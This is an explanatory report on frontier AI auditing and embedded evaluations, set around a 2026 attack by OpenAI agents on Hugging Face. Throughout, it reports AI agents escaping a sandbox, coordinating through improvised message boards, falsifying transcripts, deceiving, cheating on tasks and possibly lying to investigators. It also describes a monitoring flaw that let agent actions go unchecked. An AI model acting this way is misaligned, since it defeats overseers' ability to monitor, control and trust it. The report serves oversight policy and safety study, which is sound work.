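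Both sides also agreed that the investigators would not judge OpenAI's safeguards or its planned fixes. The report is good evidence of what the agents did, but Hugging Face cannot learn from it whether to expect another attack. METR had itself described a fuller investigation in July. Such an investigation would trace the misbehaviour to its causes in training, assess whether the developer's remedies would work, and could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

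Most transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse them. It made errors that they did not notice for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. The agents had also falsified small passages in about 7% of the transcripts. METR found no sign of larger falsifications but acknowledges that it might have missed some.

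### The AI Assurance Levels

Six months before the attack, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed much deeper audits in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They warned against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor judges a whole company by one part of it. The best-known model may not be the riskiest, for example, and agents that are safe separately may be dangerous together. A company can also change a model's tools or filters after the audit, or protect its public website well but leave the model's files exposed to theft.

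Their paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

| Level | Main access | Duration | What the auditor could still miss | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | API access to versions of one system, some internal documents, a few key staff | Usually a few weeks | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | Already possible |
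| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the model's internal data, samples of logs, decision records, past incidents, staff from across the company | At least several months | Problems in places the auditor did not sample, long-running concealment | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Full access to every model, and authority to examine any system or decision | Several years | Very sophisticated deception, such as interference with the monitoring | Uncertain, perhaps early 2027 |
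| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections by several independent teams | Continuous | Entirely new methods of evasion, compromised hardware | Uncertain, perhaps late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor mostly takes the company's word and can say only that it found no glaring problems, which resembles what other auditors call limited assurance. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, for example by repeating some of the company's own tests. An AAL-3 conclusion is very likely to be true. An AAL-4 conclusion should hold even if the company is determined to cheat. Brundage and colleagues envision using AAL-4 for purposes such as checking an agreement between the United States and China.

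They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1 and $1 million or more at AAL-2. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

Levels such as AAL-3 grade how much assurance an audit provides, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude with very high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

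### Would a deeper audit have caught it?

An AAL-1 audit of OpenAI in June 2026 would probably have missed the risk for the same reasons as a pre-release test. An AAL-2 audit would have had a chance of finding it, because that level includes interviews and records of past incidents. Several researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to improvise message boards since at least May. If staff already knew this in June, an auditor who asked about odd behaviour in training might have heard about it. But staff may have learned it only after the attack, and an AAL-2 auditor who sampled other parts of the company would have found nothing.

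AAL-3 would have offered the best chance. OpenAI told METR that on 26 June, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a model gained administrator access to the system that later carried the messages. An auditor continuously monitoring that system could have treated this as a warning. But in January, Brundage and colleagues had thought AAL-3 very difficult and did not expect it before 2027.

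Apollo Research's proposal would also have given outsiders better access to the evidence. In its training-run assessments, evaluators would test unfinished versions of the model, inspect the data and tasks used in training, and review what staff did when they noticed something wrong. Anyone who read the records of training runs from May onwards could have come across the message boards. But Apollo Research suggested starting with narrow slices of data or outdated training runs, and nobody could have set up even a pilot in the few days before the attack.

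No audit that had been proposed and was practical by July would have been likely to prevent the incident. That judgement is made in hindsight, now that we know which system to watch. In June, an auditor would have had to pick that system out from everything else at OpenAI and then persuade someone to act.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR had already tried a deeper examination at another company, Anthropic. For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR worked with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to study what new models could get away with inside the companies that built them. One METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic in March. According to the podcaster Robert Wiblin, the staff member's task was to imagine being an evil version of Claude, Anthropic's model, and work out how to operate outside the company's control without being caught.

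He found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. Charnock and colleagues describe one in which changing a single setting made the monitoring system misclassify what agents were doing, so it was much less likely to check them. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. An outsider with only API access could hardly have found it.

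An online summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* reports that researchers analysed 44 incidents of misbehaviour and found deception in about 25. It also reports that agents cheated in at least 16% of their successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. These counts show that agents sometimes deceive and cheat, but a collection of known incidents cannot show how often they do so in ordinary use.

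The assessment at Anthropic involved one person and covered only some of the company's monitoring systems. Charnock and colleagues describe it as the first of its kind, which would mean the other three companies had had no comparable assessment. The weaknesses identified suggest that a skilled outsider can find useful things quickly, but they don't show how many remained after three weeks, or what someone would have found at OpenAI before July.

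### GovAI's plan for embedded assessments

After the summer's incidents, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's. The GovAI paper, published in September, sets out what the evaluators should examine and how. It focuses on the developer's own use of AI and prioritizes three areas.

The first thing an outside evaluator must see is how the developer monitors its agents. Suppose monitors cover 90% of what agents do, flag 80% of the harmful actions they cover, and staff respond properly to 75% of the flags. The company then catches 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 54% of harmful actions, but a test of the monitoring software alone would give a figure of 80%. The evaluator therefore needs to see which activity never reaches the monitors, as with the flaw at Anthropic, and how staff respond to flags.

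Evaluators should also examine the agents' permissions and try to get around the restrictions on them. Finally, they should study alignment, or whether models pursue the goals their developers intend. They should check for deception and cheating on tasks throughout a model's life, and judge whether current training methods will still work on more capable models.

The paper then asks seven questions about how to run an assessment.

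| Question | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| What should evaluators examine? | At least monitoring, permissions and alignment |
| How should they gather information? | Through systems, staff and documents, with the same access as employees who do similar work; the developer should give reasons for any refusal |
| How long should an assessment last? | It should be continuous |
| When should it take place? | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
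| What terms should govern it? | Access, security, independence and legal protection, all agreed beforehand |
| What should the public learn? | Detailed findings at least every three months, with only sensitive information removed |
| Who should hear serious concerns? | A senior employee responsible for safety, then the board, and eventually a government body if they fail to act |

Much of this addresses problems other auditors have met, such as slow change between visits and better behaviour during inspection weeks. An evaluator who works beside the staff can also compare a written policy with what people do. The developer could instead build a copy of its systems for outsiders to test, but it would have to keep the copy up to date, and the outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was accurate.

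The paper mentions exit clauses that could reassure developers about their reputations by letting them withdraw before the evaluators publish. This would weaken the paper's other options, because the published assessments could then look too favourable, as New York's hiring audits may have done.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer. For example, before July, OpenAI could have claimed that agents in separate sandboxes could not communicate, and an evaluator with access to the sandboxes could have tried to disprove it. This approach also makes the scope of the assessment clear, because readers can see which claims the evaluators tested and which the developer never made.

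If evaluators test only a developer's claims, the developer may make only claims it expects to survive, or may overlook serious risks. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures for this reason, and GovAI's researchers hope that embedded evaluators will come across risks nobody had thought to ask about. Evaluators could test the developer's claims and also keep some time to look wherever they like.

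On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed up four assessors, including Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire, for a first phase of embedded assessments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls them credible partners and welcomes the work, but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September.

### Secrets and security

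Developers have good reason to worry about giving outsiders access. An evaluator could overhear a research plan at lunch and later work for a competitor. Apollo Research points out that some secrets, such as training data, are valuable mainly in bulk. A developer can protect these by keeping the data on its own computers and limiting how much leaves. An idea that fits into a sentence is much harder to protect, because an evaluator can remember it after leaving.

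Charnock and colleagues suggest protecting secrets of this kind with confidentiality agreements and a waiting period before evaluators may join a competitor. The developer's own employees may be able to join one without waiting, so an evaluator could be the smaller risk in this respect. Working on the developer's premises also avoids sending passwords and sensitive files over the internet.

Remote testing has its own dangers. OpenAI disclosed that its models had gone beyond their intended boundaries in tests run by two outside partners. Running such tests on the developer's premises would avoid relying on a partner's sandbox, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from OpenAI's own sandbox.

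Evaluators also need to keep their tests secret, because a developer that sees the questions can train its model to answer them, which makes the test useless. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that both sides need protection. Software already exists that lets an evaluator test a model without the developer seeing the test or the evaluator seeing the model. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried it, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

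### Too few evaluators and immature methods

Few organisations can do outside assessments, and running them continuously at several companies would take people away from other testing and research. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls outside assessment "relatively nascent" and notes that a company's own staff know its systems best. Apollo Research replies that outsiders can specialise in detecting scheming and apply what they learn at one developer to the next. Standard contracts would save some time, and demand may attract more people to the field.

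Evaluators can also use AI to do more of the analysis, but this has drawbacks. METR says it could not have completed the OpenAI investigation in the time available without AI, but that careful human researchers would have made fewer mistakes. And if evaluators depend on the models they are evaluating, a dishonest model could mislead them about itself.

A larger staff would not help much if nobody knew how to interpret the results. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from a test about how a model behaves outside the test's particular setting. Anka Reuel, a Stanford University researcher, said that tests become less accurate as they cover whole systems or groups of agents. She also co-wrote the GovAI paper, so even supporters of embedded assessments have these doubts. Apollo Research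 admits that even with perfect access, nobody would know the right way to test for scheming.

One argument for starting audits before the methods are mature is that evaluators cannot develop methods for systems they are not allowed to see. Evaluators can also check whether their tests work. A post by Redwood Research describes planting misbehaviour in a model similar to the real one and checking whether an alignment test catches it, much as the BMJ planted errors in manuscripts to test its reviewers. The post argues that the evidence from such exercises is still weak, because a model with planted faults may be easier to catch than one that developed its own.

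### Evaluators who think like their hosts

An evaluator who spends months at a company may start to see its risks the way the staff do, as NASA's reviewers did with the damaged seals. The staff would teach the evaluator which warnings matter and which ones everybody ignores.

METR is unusually frank about a related pressure in its report on the OpenAI incident. It says that it depends on good relationships with developers and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. The three investigators had by then spent only six days at OpenAI.

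AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers and others, offers a partial remedy. It asks each company to host several organisations with different viewpoints and to let them publish their disagreements with each other and with the company's staff. If one team had come to treat message boards as a harmless quirk, another might still object.

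This works only if the teams think differently. In a small field, evaluators may have trained together, and they may use the same methods and hope to work for the same few companies. For example, two organisations took part in the OpenAI investigation, but the team member from Redwood Research was working under contract to METR, and the two organisations wrote one report.

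## Are auditors of frontier AI independent, and do their findings bind?

After investigating OpenAI, METR acknowledged that evaluators who hope to be invited back have a reason to soften their criticism. That incentive is stronger or weaker depending on who picks the evaluator, who pays, who may publish the findings, and what the company must do about a bad finding. In the voluntary arrangements of autumn 2026, the company being evaluated decided most of these things itself.

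### Anthropic's choice of Accenture

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company. Six days later Anthropic named the first, the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic says it chose Accenture because the firm helps businesses and governments put AI to use, and so knows how organisations use it in practice.

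Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. That averages $200 million a year from each, about fifteen times the $13.6 million that METR received in contributions in 2024, according to CNBC (2026). Anthropic will pay Accenture directly because, it says, the work is important and urgent. In the long term, it thinks the money should come from governments or a common pool.

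On the day of the announcement, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on embedded evaluators. Its signatories want evaluators to do no other significant business with the developers they examine, and to accept no payment that depends on their findings. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, under a partnership announced in December 2025. On a plain reading, Accenture does not meet the letter's condition on commercial ties.

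The direct payment would pass the other test if Accenture's fee is the same whatever it finds. But even without a bonus for a clean report, auditors in Gujarat could hope that one would win them next year's contract. Accenture may also lose business if its own evaluators damage Claude's reputation among the clients it advises. This is a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that Accenture will be lenient. A large consultancy also depends less on any one client than a small evaluator does.

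Leniency could be easier to spot if other evaluators examined the same systems. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the deal is not exclusive and that Anthropic planned to name more evaluators.

### Evaluators who take no fee

METR took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the attack on Hugging Face, and says it accepts no money from AI companies or their executives. Donors, who can have interests of their own, had promised it about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. However, METR found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring that the company had missed,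 which is some evidence against favouritism.

A company can influence what an evaluator writes even if the evaluator refuses a fee. METR recently assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, could speed up AI research. Anthropic had the chance to review and edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text. METR disclosed this, so readers can allow for it, but they can't tell from the disclosure alone what Anthropic changed, if anything.

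### The terms of OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI's Sam Altman matched Amodei's promise the same day. In November, OpenAI announced four pilots in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors are Apollo Research, METR, the non-profit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. METR's pilot concerns reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model when its attempts succeed.

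| Assessor | What it will examine | A main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI decides which employees it may speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
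| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve each member of the team. OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which is reasonable for people who will handle unreleased models. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals.

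Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation would not let OpenAI have the final say on so much or set different terms for each assessor. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports researchers' doubts about the restrictions.

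Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem to have permission to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

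### Who may publish

Before the pilots, OpenAI had set out principles for outside assessors that included time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Delaying publication makes sense when a report describes a way to bypass a safeguard and the bypass still works. The Forum's signatories accept temporary redactions to protect security, privacy, customers' information and intellectual property.

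Transluce controls what its report concludes, but OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and "other non-public information", which could cover almost everything an evaluator learns inside a company. A more serious restriction is that Transluce cannot publish results about internal models. If it had tested the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack under these terms, it could not have told Hugging Face or the public what it found, though it could have told the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the full report.

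Apollo Research has different restrictions, which Mowshowitz quotes. It cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from the report, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits in public as essential.

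Apollo seems to have used that right almost immediately. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps so much that Apollo could not reach a conclusion. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If this report is accurate, Apollo had no power to lift the restriction, although it could warn the public about it.

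The terms that Transluce has published do not commit OpenAI to act on a bad finding. Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee. But if Transluce concluded that OpenAI's alignment tests missed most deception, OpenAI could still release its next model on schedule.

### The dismissed researchers

An embedded evaluator depends on employees who are willing to talk. On 8 October 2026, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before, published a letter to the company's safety leadership. They warned that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers.

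Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that the company told him verbally, without details, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports. Korbak believes OpenAI actually dismissed him for warning about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

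Balesni, who also worked on the investigation, gave a similar account. He said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

OpenAI rejects these accounts. Its research leaders said in a statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that an investigation had found the three broke clear rules on sensitive information. They said the breach of trust went beyond what the letter described, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They added that the company agreed with the letter that models should remain possible to monitor, and that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. OpenAI announced the four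 pilots five weeks later.

It is unclear from the public record who is right. OpenAI has not described the breach, citing the privacy of employment matters, and the researchers say they do not know what they did wrong. A company must be able to dismiss someone who leaks secrets. But even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals, employees who do not know what is allowed may avoid evaluators altogether. Balesni wrote that former colleagues feared their personal phones would be searched for messages to outside groups.

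The Forum's conditions would protect evaluators from retaliation but do not mention the employees who talk to them. An assessment contract could protect these employees by listing what they may discuss without asking permission.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a one-page accord at the White House. It encourages each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" and makes each responsible for developing its own technology safely. The accord is voluntary, so a company can choose its own auditor and ignore the findings without breaking any law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and has praised the industry's "self-policing".

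The accord may even have made it easier to do less. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI saying that the pilots support its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge of employee-like access. He fears that the company is retreating from that pledge. If so, the standard has drifted, and OpenAI is measuring itself against the easier of two promises.

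### What the laws require

American states have gone further than the federal government, though few of their rules yet require an outside audit. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers. In September 2026 the state added two laws about auditors. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors who check compliance with state law, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

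These laws help create a supply of auditors but don't require frontier developers to hire one. California must publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and finish the main work on the register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. Nobody can say how strict the criteria will be until the state publishes them. Anthropic supported both bills in August, and OpenAI endorsed them on the day Governor Gavin Newsom signed them.

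Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits of frontier developers from 2028. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, instead requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly outside audits, but legislators dropped that requirement.

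The European Union's AI Act gives its regulator much more power. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act does not require them to hire an auditor, but a code of practice that developers can follow to show they comply calls for independent outside evaluation, with some exceptions, such as when a company cannot find a qualified evaluator.

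Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can include source code. The Commission can then order the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide sales, which would be $1.2 billion for a company with sales of $40 billion. That is over a thousand times New York's penalty for a first violation.

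These powers apply to models on the European market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use only for research before release. The Act might therefore not have covered the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

### California's expert group

Newsom also asked a group of experts whether California should require auditors inside frontier companies and an emergency way to shut models down. Their report was due on 16 November, and he released it two days later. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) names the four experts who advised on it: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. (Reich had also signed the Forum's letter.)

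A California proposal would have the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and use. The state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or expertise, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. It would also consider having officials assign evaluations, so that companies no longer chose their evaluators. Developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. The state could order a company to shut down a dangerous system if the company refused to contain it.

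So far these are only recommendations. California's legislators returned to work on 7 December and can now propose bills, and a new governor, Xavier Becerra, will soon replace Newsom. In the same week as the report, the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. He alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. A court could therefore impose consequences before any new audit law does, but only after the harm is done.

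### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

Some reformers want to take both decisions away from the companies. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares AI auditing to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could effectively shop for the rating they wanted. She suggests in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators.

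A pool would not be enough if each company could still choose its evaluator, because a lenient one would still be the most attractive. Public assignment addresses this, and the Gujarat experiment supports combining it with central funding and back-checks. But it would be much harder to back-check a judgement that a model is deceptive than a chimney reading.

The state would also have to know which evaluators can do which job. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and his colleagues warn that AI evaluation needs specialists in fields from cybersecurity to mental health. The evaluator METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. If officials drew at random from all registered auditors, they could easily send the wrong team, so they would need to draw from a shortlist of auditors qualified for the job.

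Others expect a private market to build this expertise faster. Vals AI, which tests models on industry tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million. Fathom, a non-profit, proposed in 2025 that governments license private verification organisations. It helped to draft the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 that includes such organisations. Fathom's head, Andrew Freedman, expects a lot of capital to flow into the field, but thinks it needs government oversight because evaluators who rely on AI companies for revenue may "start rubber-stamping stuff".

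Licensing evaluators prevents rubber-stamping only if the licensing body can detect it, which in Gujarat took back-checks. A state could do the same for AI by hiring a second evaluator to repeat part of each assessment. Siegel-Singh suggests that evaluators share their results so that others can judge their work. This would cost less, but it would work only if companies let evaluators publish enough.

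### Do early mandates lock in weak standards?

O'Shaughnessy warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment to satisfy a law. This can leave assessors with less internal support for deeper changes. New York City's hiring audits and the DNA laboratories' test reports show that people can comply with a weak standard and learn little. The danger may be greater with frontier AI because researchers have not agreed on how to test for scheming or judge a company's safeguards.

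Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the auditor register, worries that companies may commission voluntary tests to reassure the public without any real wish to find problems. She thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. Waiting to impose them would also let OpenAI keep deciding what Transluce can see.

The two concerns apply to different parts of a mandate. A law that fixed a particular benchmark in 2027 could be out of date within months. But legislators could set rules on who chooses the evaluator, what companies may redact and which refusals of access must become public without knowing the best test for deception. They could settle these rules first and let a regulator revise the technical criteria. They would still have to make sure the revisions happened, since evaluators and companies may both grow comfortable with a test that companies know how to pass.

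### Does a finding count if nobody can stop the model?

The last position is that only a regulator that can stop deployment can make companies act on an audit. The field experiments partly support this, since in Gujarat the plants with the most to fear from the regulator made almost all the cuts in pollution. Without such a regulator, an AI company about to release a profitable model may lose less from a critical report than from a delay.

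Audit findings can still matter when punishment is unlikely. Officials in Java stole less when they expected to be exposed in front of their neighbours, although prosecution was rare. METR could not punish OpenAI, but its account of the Hugging Face attack gave legislators, customers and journalists evidence they could use. Publicity is a less reliable check when the company can keep results about its internal models out of the report.

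A power to stop deployment can also come too late. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own tests, so an order against releasing their model would not have prevented the attack. California's proposed shutdown power could apply in such a case, but officials would first have to learn what was happening. Even a 48-hour reporting deadline could be too slow, since the agents began to cooperate within a few hours.

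Most bad findings would be less dramatic, such as that a monitor misses a tenth of what agents do. A regulator that could only shut a system down would probably do little about them, much as Gujarat's officials sent little more than a letter to plants slightly over the pollution limit. The regulator would also need smaller penalties, such as a fine for each week a fault goes unrepaired or a temporary ban on giving agents certain permissions.
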